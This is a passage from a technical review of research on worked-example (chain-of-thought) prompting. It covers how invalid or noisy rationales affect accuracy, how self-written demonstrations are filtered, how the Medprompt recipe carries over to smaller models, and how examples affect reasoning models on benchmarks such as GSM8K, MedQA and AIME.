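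The other types of example show the same pattern. Averaged over all three types, GPT-4's answers raised scores by 3.2 points for Llama 2 and 3.1 for GPT-3.5, while random answers lowered them by 2.1 and 2.2. Bad answers seem to have hurt the two models about equally, despite a large difference in ability. But the harm depends on both how many mistakes a model makes and how much each one misleads it, and the hand check of example accuracy covered only GPT-3.5.

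Llama 2 probably had difficulty writing five solved problems and then answering the question, all in a set format. Older models had also stopped following the format in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

Gwak and colleagues found the opposite effect when they forbade written reasoning. With one example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.5% on GSM8K when it wrote the example in the same pass as its answer and 11.6% when it received the example in its prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, going from one example to four raised the single-pass score from 35.2% to 38.2% but lowered the score with examples in the prompt from 33.6% to 32.4%. The two results can both be right, because a short example without reasoning is easier to write than five full solutions, and writing it may help the model prepare to answer.

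### Examples with deliberately bad reasoning

Several experiments deliberately altered hand-written rationales, so the researchers could control exactly what was wrong. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote all eight of the standard arithmetic demonstrations with invalid steps. In one question, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the model must find how many are left after they eat 35. The altered rationale subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39, the correct answer. Seven of the eight altered examples still end in the right answer.

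In another version, the rationales were unrelated to their questions. A question about Leah's chocolates, for example, came with a calculation of the length of Patricia's hair, which used different numbers and reached a different answer. The table gives accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions.

| Model | Answers only | Valid rationales | Invalid rationales | Unrelated rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 16.4% |
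| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 16.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Wang and colleagues stressed that models keep 80 to 90% of their performance, measured as total accuracy, when the examples contain invalid reasoning. For text-davinci-002, invalid reasoning preserved 81% of the accuracy but only 73% of the improvement over examples with answers alone. The 9-point drop in accuracy is much larger than chance would explain. PaLM kept 76% of its improvement, text-davinci-003 kept 92%, and Flan-PaLM kept all of it.

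The two stronger models lost less, although PaLM, the weakest, lost less than text-davinci-002. The researchers attributed the pattern to prior knowledge of the task. Flan-PaLM had already been trained on arithmetic problems with written reasoning, and none of the changes to its demonstrations made much difference.

Unrelated rationales hurt the other three models far more. This is consistent with the good results from random examples, because the two studies tested different kinds of relevance. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, the example questions had little to do with the test question, but each solution answered its own question. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the solutions didn't address the questions they were paired with, and text-davinci-002 copied this mismatch. In 15 of the 20 outputs they read, its reasoning was about something other than the test question.

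Other experiments found little harm from invalid steps. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, wrote three invalid rationales with correct final answers for each task in BIG-Bench Hard. With Codex, these did nearly as well on average as valid rationales and better than answers alone. The researchers also found mistakes, such as −61 × −3 = 123, in the hand-written rationales that others had been using for three of the tasks.

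*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored 79.2% and 89.5% on GSM8K with invalid demonstrations, about the same as with valid ones. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and it did about as well with a worked example full of errors as with a correct one.

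### When mistakes do harm

Most of these tests used familiar tasks, on which the model could ignore a bad method and use one it already knew. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, used less familiar tasks, including addition in base 9. They kept the correct steps and answers in three demonstrations but inserted extra steps that were either wrong, such as adding 5 and 9 as if in base 10, or irrelevant, such as naming the Earth's oceans.

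| GPT-3.5's task | Clean rationales | Irrelevant steps added | Wrong steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| Instructions into symbols | 32.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Family relationships | 45.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

These figures are averages over three amounts of noise. With six wrong steps added to the eight correct ones, accuracy on base-9 addition fell to 6.0%. The drop was much larger than on GSM8K, even though every correct step was still there. Irrelevant but true statements lowered accuracy by 14 points, so part of the drop came from interrupting the calculation. But wrong steps lowered it by 33 points, probably because base-10 arithmetic is the default that the model had to override.

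The harm from wrong examples also depends on how many there are. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately, with models that included Llama 3.1 8B. For wrong reasoning on GSM8K, they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division but kept the right answers. For wrong answers, they kept the reasoning and changed the final number. Neither change did much harm with four or five examples, but with 40, each roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on Date Understanding.

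On Coin Flip, which has yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell sharply as the number of examples with reversed answers grew, because the model learned to reverse its own answers. Examples with reversed reasoning but correct answers did little harm. Random wrong numbers on GSM8K don't follow an equally simple rule that the model could learn, and accuracy fell more gradually there.

Llama 3.1 8B did well with long prompts that included its own wrong solutions, but those were natural failed attempts, which may contain many good steps before they go wrong. Yang and colleagues instead made the same kind of change to every example, so the prompt consistently demonstrated a false procedure. A model's own mistakes could be similarly consistent if it misunderstands a whole type of question, as in the bad cluster that Zhang and colleagues found.

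### Labelling the mistakes

Wrong explanations can even help if the prompt identifies them as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo four examples, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one labelled as wrong. A program made each wrong explanation by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct one. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 67.2% to 81.6% on SVAMP.

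The SVAMP baseline was weak, since examples with answers alone scored 69.3%. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, five kinds of wrong explanation all helped, by 6.8 to 11 points, and those with faulty logic helped least. The type of mistake therefore seems to matter less than having a second, labelled explanation. A comparison with two correct explanations per example would show whether the contrast itself matters. The experiment used only one model, so it does not show whether weaker models could use labelled mistakes in the same way.

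Zhou and colleagues repaired bad demonstrations by having the model rewrite each noisy rationale with a clean one shown beside it. They then selected among the rewritten versions and took a vote over several answers. This improved accuracy by an average of 17.8%, but someone still had to supply a rationale known to be sound.

### Testing a rationale on similar questions

The invalid chocolate rationale would pass an answer check because it ends in the correct answer, 39. A model can produce something similar if it reaches an answer by a shortcut or from memory and then writes a justification for it. One sign is that the answer stays the same when a researcher cuts the rationale short or inserts a mistake. But the finished text may look just like reasoning that led to the answer, with the same question, rationale and correct result.

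The stricter filter that Ye and colleagues used addresses this by testing whether the method in a rationale works on other questions. If Leah had 20 chocolates, her sister had 50 and they ate 30, the correct answer would be 40. The invalid method gives 50 − 20 = 30, then 30 + 30 = 60, then 60 − 6 = 54. For mathematics, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and a short program that follows the same reasoning. An ordinary answer check removes those with wrong answers.
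2. A search finds 15 similar training questions, and a language model picks three with the same logical structure.
3. The model fits the program to each new question by changing the input values but not the formula, and a computer runs it.
4. The rationale stays in the pool only if all three results are correct.

In symbols, with N similar questions and a threshold δ, the procedure keeps a rationale if:

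> (number of correct results) / N ≥ δ

Here N is 3 and δ is 1. In one case, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the program computes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. The same formula should give 75 for a farm that produces 40 gallons of milk, keeps 5 and another 10, and sells the rest for $3 a gallon. But the model changed the formula when it adapted the program and got −5, so the test rejected a sound rationale.

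Passing the test shows that a method generalizes, but the model may not have used that method. It could have remembered the answer and written a good method afterwards. Ye and colleagues accept that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a rationale to reflect the real reasoning. This matters less for demonstrations, since a method that works is useful to the reader even if the writer didn't rely on it. A larger concern is that the program might silently correct a mistake in the written rationale, but people checked 500 of the surviving GSM8K demonstrations and found no faulty reasoning.

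The table compares the full method with an ordinary answer check, averaged over the same five mathematics tests as before.

| Model | Answer check | Full method | Gain | Share of errors eliminated | Rationales kept, answer check / full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8% | 70.0% | 1.1 | 4% | 86% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0% | 84.9% | 3.9 | 20% | 93% / 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.9% | 89.1% | 3.2 | 23% | 91% / 53% |
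| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 90.4% | 3.6 | 27% | 88% / 54% |

The weakest model gained the least, although it had the most errors to correct. Part of the gain came from showing programs alongside the written rationales. When the prompt contained only written rationales, Llama averaged 0.1 points higher with the stricter filter than with the answer check, while Qwen2.5 averaged 3.2 points higher. Llama did benefit from the filter on DROP, so the weak result may be specific to mathematics.

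A stricter filter leaves fewer examples to choose from, which can lower accuracy. When Ye and colleagues randomly cut Llama's answer-checked pool to the size of the filtered one, its GSM8K score fell from 81.9% to 79.2%, so filtering had to offset that loss before it could produce any gain. Requiring success on five similar questions instead of three gave greater certainty that Qwen2.5's examples were correct, but it shrank the pool from 4,239 examples to 2,417 and lowered the GSM8K score from 91.7% to 87.8%, below the 91.6% from the simple answer check. A smaller pool probably also makes the examples chosen for each test question less relevant.

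The method also depends on the model that writes and adapts the programs. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B for both steps, only 25% of the rationales were kept and Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell to 87.5%. That is 4 points lower than with the answer check alone, although Ye and colleagues took the result as a sign of robustness because most of the accuracy remained. If a weak model has to run the program-based test on its own rationales, the answer check alone may work better.

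## Repeating a full prompting recipe on other models: the case of Medprompt

Medprompt uses the simple answer check and combines self-written rationales with retrieved examples and voting. With this recipe, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 81.7% when given a plain question. Other researchers have since tried versions of it on weaker models, and the results range from gains of about 20 percentage points to losses of about 15. Most of them changed something besides the model, often the source of the rationales, so each model's overall gain or loss is hard to interpret on its own.

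### How Medprompt works

The recipe of Nori and colleagues has a preparation stage, which runs once, and an answering stage, which runs for every test question. In the preparation stage:

1. An embedding model turns each training question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. GPT-4 writes a rationale for each training question, and the answer check removes the failures.
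3. The program stores the remaining questions in a pool, with their vectors, rationales and answers.

In the answering stage:

1. The program computes the test question's vector and retrieves the five closest questions in the pool, with their rationales.
2. It puts these five demonstrations before the test question and shuffles the test question's answer options.
3. GPT-4 writes a rationale and picks an option. The program repeats this five times, with a new shuffle each time.
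4. The option that GPT-4 picked most often becomes the final answer.

For two vectors u and v, the program measures closeness by the cosine distance:

> distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

Shuffling counteracts a model's tendency to favour options by their position. Suppose a model picks option A whenever it can't work out the answer. If the options stayed in the same order, all five runs could pick A even though each was a guess. Shuffling spreads those guesses over different answers, so two runs that reach the right answer may be enough to win the vote.

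Nothing in the recipe is specific to medicine. On eight other tests, in subjects including law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, it raised GPT-4's average by 7.3 points over a plain prompt, compared with 7.1 on the medical tests. Nori and colleagues also set aside a fifth of each medical test while developing the method, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest. The gains therefore hold for new questions and subjects, at least with GPT-4.

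### What each part added with GPT-4

*The Power of Prompting*, Microsoft's announcement of Medprompt, reports GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA as the researchers added the method's parts one at a time.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples, answers only | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Five random examples with GPT-4's rationales | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Five similar examples with GPT-4's rationales | 88.4% | 1.1 |
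| The same, with a vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | 1.8 |

With 20 examples and 11 votes, the score rose to 90.6%.

Retrieving similar examples instead of using random ones added only 14 correct answers out of 1,273, or about 1.1 points. That is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points, so this test alone can't establish that similar examples are better. Voting added 23 correct answers.

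Nori and colleagues warned that each part's measured gain depends on the order in which they added the parts. Voting, for example, might have added more to a plain prompt, which leaves more errors to correct. Averaging each part's gain over every possible order would divide the credit more fairly, but it would take many more test runs.

The steps also don't include GPT-4 with an instruction to reason and no examples, which would be a useful comparison. When the researchers added rationales to the examples, GPT-4 also began to write out its own reasoning before answering, and some of the 3.4 points may come from that change alone. The plain prompt in the follow-up study, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), ends in an opening bracket, so the model fills in an option letter straight away. If the original experiments used the same format, the first two rows measure GPT-4 without any written reasoning.

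### Why hand-written demonstrations fall short

GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the clinicians' fixed demonstrations, 6.4 points below its score with the full recipe. The published results allow a rough breakdown of this gap.

| Change | Accuracy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples with clinicians' rationales | 83.8% | |
| GPT-4's rationales in place of the clinicians' | 86.9% | 3.1 |
| Random examples in place of the fixed ones | 87.3% | 0.4 |
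| Similar examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | 1.8 |

About half of the shortfall comes from who wrote the rationales. Most of the rest comes from retrieval and voting, which would also work with human rationales. A hospital that already had clinicians' rationales could probably recover some of the difference by shuffling the answer options and taking a vote, without using a model to generate rationales.

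The clinicians' rationales also did no better than five random examples without rationales, which gave 83.9%. This suggests that hand-written rationales can be accurate and still help a strong model little more than answers alone. The comparison doesn't prove that the rationales were useless, because the two prompts probably used different questions.

It is harder to explain the shortfall of a weaker model. Let A be its accuracy with hand-written demonstrations. Its distance from GPT-4's best result is:

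> 90.2 − A = (90.2 − 83.8) + (83.8 − A)

The first bracket is how much the missing parts add to GPT-4's score, and the second is the difference between the models' scores when both use hand-written demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 55.6% with human rationales. If those rationales were about as good as the clinicians', 6.4 of the 34.6 points would come from the missing parts and 28.2 from GPT-3.5's lower ability.

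But that calculation assumes that the missing parts would improve GPT-3.5's score as much as they improve GPT-4's. They would account for nearly half of the gap if they raised GPT-3.5's score by 15 points, but for none of it if GPT-3.5 wrote rationales too poor for the recipe to help. Finding out requires running the rest of the recipe on GPT-3.5.

### Yi-34B with GPT-4's rationales

In *OpenMedLM*, Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024) ran every step on Yi-34B, an open model from 01.AI with 34 billion parameters. They tested it on MedQA, MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams), PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) and nine medical and biological subjects from MMLU.

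| Prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Medical MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 58.4% | 55.9% | 53.4% | 72.6% |
| Five random examples, answers only | 61.5% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| Five random examples with rationales | 66.6% | 59.2% | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| Five similar examples with rationales | 69.5% | 65.7% | 72.4% | 78.7% |
| The same, with a vote over five shuffled runs | 72.6% | 68.3% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

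On MedQA, each part of the recipe added more points for Yi-34B than for GPT-4, and the total gain was 14.2 points compared with 8.5. But Yi-34B started with far more errors. The full recipe eliminated 34% of them, compared with 46% of GPT-4's, so which model benefited more depends on the measure.

Results on the other tests vary more. Rationales added 11.2 points on PubMedQA but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on the MMLU subjects, though that drop could be due to chance. Retrieval had its largest effect, 6.5 points, on MedMCQA. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions, so the closest match to a test question is probably much closer than in a smaller collection.

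However, GPT-4 wrote the rationales in Yi-34B's prompts, with up to three attempts at each question. If it never reached the correct answer, the program moved on to the next most similar question. As with AutoReason, the result does not show whether the weaker model could have written adequate rationales itself.

Maharjan and colleagues also tried the full recipe on two other open models. Mixtral scored 71.7% on MedQA. Llama 2 70B rose 20.8 points, from 46.4% with a plain question to 67.2%. The plain-question score may understate Llama 2's ability, since the same model reached 62.5% with other prompts in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022).

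Llama 2 with a plain question scored 43.8 points lower than GPT-4 with Medprompt. How much of that gap the recipe explains depends heavily on which model is used to measure its effect. Medprompt accounts for 8.5 points if its effect is measured on GPT-4, and 20.8 points if it is measured on Llama 2.

### Llama 3.1 8B and an instruction to reason

*Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference manuscript, tested parts of Medprompt on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the GPT-4 and Yi-34B results, its experiments included a prompt that told the model to reason but gave no examples.

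| Prompt | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 47.39% |
| Five random examples, answers only | 41.66% |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 64.03% |
| Five random examples with rationales | 60.73% |
| Five similar examples with rationales | 61.30% |
| One similar example with a rationale | 57.22% |

The instruction alone did better than any of the examples. If the researchers had tested only Medprompt's own sequence of prompts, they would have seen a gain of 14 points from the plain question to similar examples with rationales, and the recipe would have looked like a success.

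The published results for GPT-4 don't support the manuscript's description of this as a reversal, because they don't include a step with an instruction and no examples. GPT-4 might have shown the same pattern. The two models differ more clearly in how they respond to examples that give only answers, which raised GPT-4's score by 2.2 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7.

The researchers suggest that small models have trouble ignoring misleading details in examples. They think a single example did the most harm because the model relied on it too heavily, while five examples gave it a wider range of patterns. They did not test this explanation.

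Several things limit what the experiment can show about self-generated demonstrations:

- It does not say who wrote the rationales or whether they passed an answer check. If Llama wrote them, its mistakes could explain the drop. If a stronger model did, the problem more likely lies in how Llama uses examples.
- It never combined voting with examples, so it did not run the full recipe.
- It covers only one model and one test, with one set of prompt wordings.

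The manuscript is labeled as under review for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. There seems to be no public record that the conference accepted it.

The number of test questions is also unclear. The method section refers to MedQA's test questions, but a footnote gives a total of more than 14,000. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that the English-language collection has 12,723 questions, with 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. None of the six percentages in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,273, so the researchers probably used a different set.

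The number of test questions affects how far the main result can be trusted. The bare instruction's 2.7-point lead over similar examples would be about 1.4 standard errors with 1,273 questions, which could easily be chance, but over four with 12,000 or more. A set that large would have to include training questions, so some prompts might have contained the test question as an example. But similar examples did only 0.6 points better than random ones, so there is no sign that this happened.

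### The same comparison on another 8-billion-parameter model

Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha, a medical version of Llama 3 8B, gave a different result. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla, 2024) tested it with and without retrieved examples. In both conditions, the model reasoned before answering, and a vote over five shuffled runs decided the final answer. One of the paper's four tests, CareQA, comes from Spain's examination for specialist health training.

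| Test | No examples | Five similar examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.05% | 69.60% | +4.55 |
| MedMCQA | 58.91% | 59.55% | +0.64 |
| CareQA | 68.49% | 68.65% | +0.16 |
| Medical MMLU | 75.56% | 75.55% | −0.01 |

The examples came from each test's validation questions, and the program generated their rationales at run time, apparently with the same model. This makes the experiment the closest repeat of Medprompt on a small model.

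The gain on MedQA is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. This suggests that small models don't always do worse with examples on this test. The extra medical training may have helped Aloe write sounder rationales, or voting may have cancelled out some of the errors that individual examples caused. But on the other three tests, the examples made almost no difference once the model was reasoning and voting.

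### Rationales from a stronger model

Bayarri-Planas and colleagues then replaced the pool of validation questions with a larger pool of training questions, and had stronger models write the rationales after being shown the correct answers. With rationales by Llama 3.1 70B, the new pool raised Aloe's average over the four tests by 2.5 points compared with the original pool, but lowered its MedQA score by 1.3. With rationales by DeepSeek-R1, it raised the average by 3.6 points and the MedQA score by 2.4.

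The gains over the original pool reflect changes in both the questions and the model that wrote the rationales. The two new pools used the same questions, so they give a better comparison of authors. DeepSeek-R1's rationales led by 1.1 points on average and by 3.6 on MedQA. On MedQA, a larger pool with a 70-billion-parameter author did not improve on the model's original examples.

In a 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1's rationales to several other models and increased the number of votes to 20. These are the MedQA results.

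| Model | Plain prompt | With examples and votes | Gain | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 81.1% | 17.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 74.2% | 12.6 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.7% | 89.4% | 9.7 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.9% | 85.3% | 7.5 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 94.4% | 11.9 | 68% |

Within both the Llama and Qwen families, the method eliminated almost the same share of errors in the smaller model as in the larger one. The smaller models gained more percentage points because they had made more errors. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues interpreted the gains differently, concluding that the method helps smaller models most because the examples make up for those models' limited knowledge.

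DeepSeek-R1 is the exception to the pattern in points, since it had the highest starting score but gained more than either of the 70-billion-parameter models. It was also the only model prompted with its own rationales, which fits the earlier evidence that models do well with text they wrote themselves. But one model is too few to separate the effect of using its own rationales from that of its general ability.

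The result for Llama 3.1 8B is hard to reconcile with *Small Model Syndrome*, in which a model of the same name scored 61.3% with retrieved examples. Twenty votes can explain only part of the 20-point difference, since moving from one reasoned answer to 20 shuffled votes added just 3.4 points on MedQA for Aloe without examples. DeepSeek-R1's rationales may have made most of the difference, but they had helped Aloe much less. A run with 20 votes and no examples would show how much the rationales helped Llama, but the published comparison includes only the plain prompt and the full set-up.

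### Self-written rationales on clinical cases

In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) had each model write its own rationales, as in the original recipe. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from a medical manual. Each case involved a series of decisions, such as which diagnoses to consider, which tests to order and how to treat the patient. A question could have several correct options, and the score was the share of them that the model selected. Each prompt had three examples, and each model's final answer came from a vote over three shuffled runs.

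All three models improved at choosing diagnostic tests, the task they had found hardest. With similar examples, GPT-4o rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, while Llama gained 17.9 points and Gemini 13.5. But GPT-4o fell from 71.1% to 56.0% at listing possible diagnoses, and most of the models also got worse at recommending treatments. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that long prompts with a fixed reasoning structure may have distracted the models from details of the case.

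The losses may also come from how they divided the cases. They first asked each model to reason through the cases step by step. Cases it answered correctly could become examples, and cases it got wrong went into the test set. The test set therefore contained many cases on which step-by-step reasoning had already failed, which puts Medprompt at a disadvantage against a plain prompt. Each model also had its own test set, so differences between the models' gains may come partly from the cases.

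The samples were also small. Only 21 cases had a question about diagnostic tests, and about 30% of those went into the example pool, leaving about 15 for testing. Few of the differences were statistically significant.

Similar examples did not consistently do better than random ones, but the pools were too small to test retrieval fairly. Nori and colleagues chose from thousands of examples, while here the program chose three from about six for questions about tests. For immediate treatment steps, the pool had only about three cases, so both methods would have had to pick nearly the same ones.

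### Which parts carried over

The three models that went through the steps separately make it possible to compare the gains on MedQA.

| Part added | GPT-4 | Yi-34B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, answers only | +2.2 | +3.1 | −5.7 |
| Rationales in the examples | +3.4 | +5.1 | +19.1 |
| Similar examples in place of random ones | +1.1 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs | +1.8 | +3.1 | +2.0 |

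Voting carried over most consistently. With no examples, it raised Llama's score from 62.8% to 64.8% on only 500 questions, which would be weak evidence alone. But Aloe also gained from voting, and *From Medprompt to o1* found that voting helped OpenAI's o1-preview, while examples had mixed effects.

The Aloe experiments also tested voting with and without shuffling the answer options. A single reasoned answer averaged 64.4% over the four tests. Without shuffling, five votes raised the average to 65.7%, and 20 votes raised it only to 65.9%. With shuffling, five votes averaged 67.0% and 20 votes averaged 68.6%. Adding votes helped little without shuffling, probably because the model's bias toward certain option positions affected every run in the same way.

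The gain from written reasoning also transferred, and for the weakest model it seems to have been larger than the gains from all the other parts combined. The Llama results suggest that most of this benefit doesn't require examples. Retrieval gave small gains on MedQA with all three models. It seems to help more with a large collection of questions, as with Yi-34B on MedMCQA, and the evidence from small collections is poor.

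The benefit of the examples is the least certain. They helped Aloe on MedQA but made almost no difference on its other tests, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with them than with a bare instruction to reason. The largest gains in weaker models came with rationales written by GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1, but those experiments did not test reasoning and voting alone for comparison. Few of the repeats had the weaker model write its own rationales, so Medprompt's success with other models is mostly evidence that voting, reasoning and rationales from a stronger model help.

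## When worked examples hurt: reasoning models

Reasoning models already work through a problem at length, so a demonstration of step-by-step reasoning may add nothing and could do harm. Models tend to imitate the examples in their prompts, so a four-line rationale may lead a model to write four lines instead of several pages. The model may also copy a step that doesn't suit the new question, and long examples leave less space for its own reasoning.

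Experiments since 2024 have produced conflicting results. Much of the disagreement comes from what the examples contained and what the researchers compared them with.

### Medprompt's parts on o1-preview

In 2024, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI tested parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. According to *From Medprompt to o1*, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain question, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with the full Medprompt method, a 59% reduction in errors. o1-preview could have seen some MedQA questions in training, but it also led by 98.2% to 92.7% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended.

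The researchers then tried the parts separately. Voting over shuffled runs improved accuracy on every test, and a more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Adding five examples significantly lowered accuracy on MedQA. Their effect on the other tests varied but was negative on average.

However, the examples apparently contained only questions and answers, so the drop does not show that worked examples hurt o1-preview. The researchers suggested that several similar examples may have confused the model. Another possibility is that examples of immediate answers led it to reason less. In a separate test, it reasoned longer and scored higher when prompted to take its time than when prompted to hurry.

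Answer-only examples do suppress reasoning in other models, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They asked 29 open models for only the final answer to GSM8K questions. The models often wrote more than 16 tokens anyway, and most of these longer answers contained some reasoning. Adding five answer-only examples cut the share of these longer answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

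The researchers also ran a version in which they began each answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens, so it had no room to reason whether or not it saw examples. In this version, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples were useful in themselves, but in the first version they did more harm than good because they stopped the models from working through the problem. The same effect may explain why answer-only examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MedQA score in *Small Model Syndrome*.

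### Full reasoning traces as examples

Ordinary worked examples might hurt a reasoning model because they are worse than what it would write itself. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by adding up to three solved problems to each prompt, with DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces in full. They chose the problems closest to each test question from a collection of 114,000.

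Three Qwen3 models and two distilled models, the latter with 7 and 32 billion parameters, all did worse with examples than without on both AIME 2025 and the hardest part of GPQA. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training smaller models on R1's output.

| Test | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | About 6–16% | Up to 35% |
| GPQA | 1–5% | 4–8% |

The losses in the distilled models count against the idea that demonstrations work best when they resemble a model's training data. DeepSeek had trained these models on text like R1's traces, yet the traces lowered their accuracy. The experiment did not include traces the models wrote themselves.

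The length of the examples may explain part of the loss in accuracy. The AIME examples averaged 6,142 tokens of reasoning and 751 of final solution, so three of them took up about 20,700 tokens. The prompt and response together could not exceed about 32,000, which left roughly 11,000 for the response. Three GPQA examples took up about 9,400 tokens, and the losses there were smaller. But one AIME example left about 25,000 tokens free and still lowered accuracy, so lack of space is probably not the only cause.

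### Copied steps and missed methods

Wang and colleagues divide the model's work into two stages. If x is the question, D the demonstrations, z the model's reasoning and y its answer, then:

> p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular line of reasoning, and the second is the probability that it then gives a particular answer. Demonstrations can affect both. To separate them, the researchers let the model reason with one example in the prompt, then removed the example before it answered. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but scores stayed below those without examples, so some of the harm must have occurred during the reasoning.

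They identified two kinds of mistake. In one, the model assumes two problems are the same because their wording is similar, and copies steps from the example. In the other, it fails to pick out a useful method and adapt it. One test question required choosing chairs from a row so that no three adjacent chairs were all chosen. The example had listed forbidden adjacent pairs of letters. Listing the forbidden patterns would have worked for the chairs too, but the model wrongly ruled out every adjacent pair.

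The evidence for copying is less convincing. One test question was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The researchers attributed this to an example that split the same digits into two groups.

But the conclusion is correct. The digits total 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, and divisibility by 11 requires it to be a multiple of 11. It is therefore either 0 or at least 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. The model may still have copied the step or left out a later condition.

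### Turning an example into advice

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), has the model extract advice from an example before it solves the test question:

1. The model compares the example question with the test question, without solving either.
2. It reads the example's reasoning and lists the methods that might transfer.
3. It solves the test question using that list, with the example's reasoning no longer in view.

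A longer version, I2S+, then has the model check its reasoning for mistakes and revise it, for up to three rounds. The table compares both versions with a simple vote among several answers, which needs no examples.

| Model and test | No examples | I2S | Vote among 3 | I2S+ | Vote among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| Distilled 14B, AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
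| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| Distilled 7B, GPQA | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| Distilled 14B, GPQA | 59.5% | 59.6% | 59.5% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0% | 40.3% | 40.1% | 42.4% | 41.9% |

I2S improved on the no-example prompt in all six cases, so demonstrations don't have to hurt a reasoning model. But voting among three answers, which Wang and colleagues consider comparable in computation, came within 0.2 points of I2S on GPQA. On AIME, I2S beat voting by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is two to four more correct answers out of 150 (30 problems, each run five times). Much of the gain from I2S may therefore come from the extra computation. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained 14 points on AIME with I2S, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7.

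### From 16 to 128 examples

Chung and colleagues reported that extra examples help reasoning models. As they added demonstrations with the dataset's own rationales, accuracy on mathematics rose for the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 and fell for Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model. The results for Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2 are less consistent.

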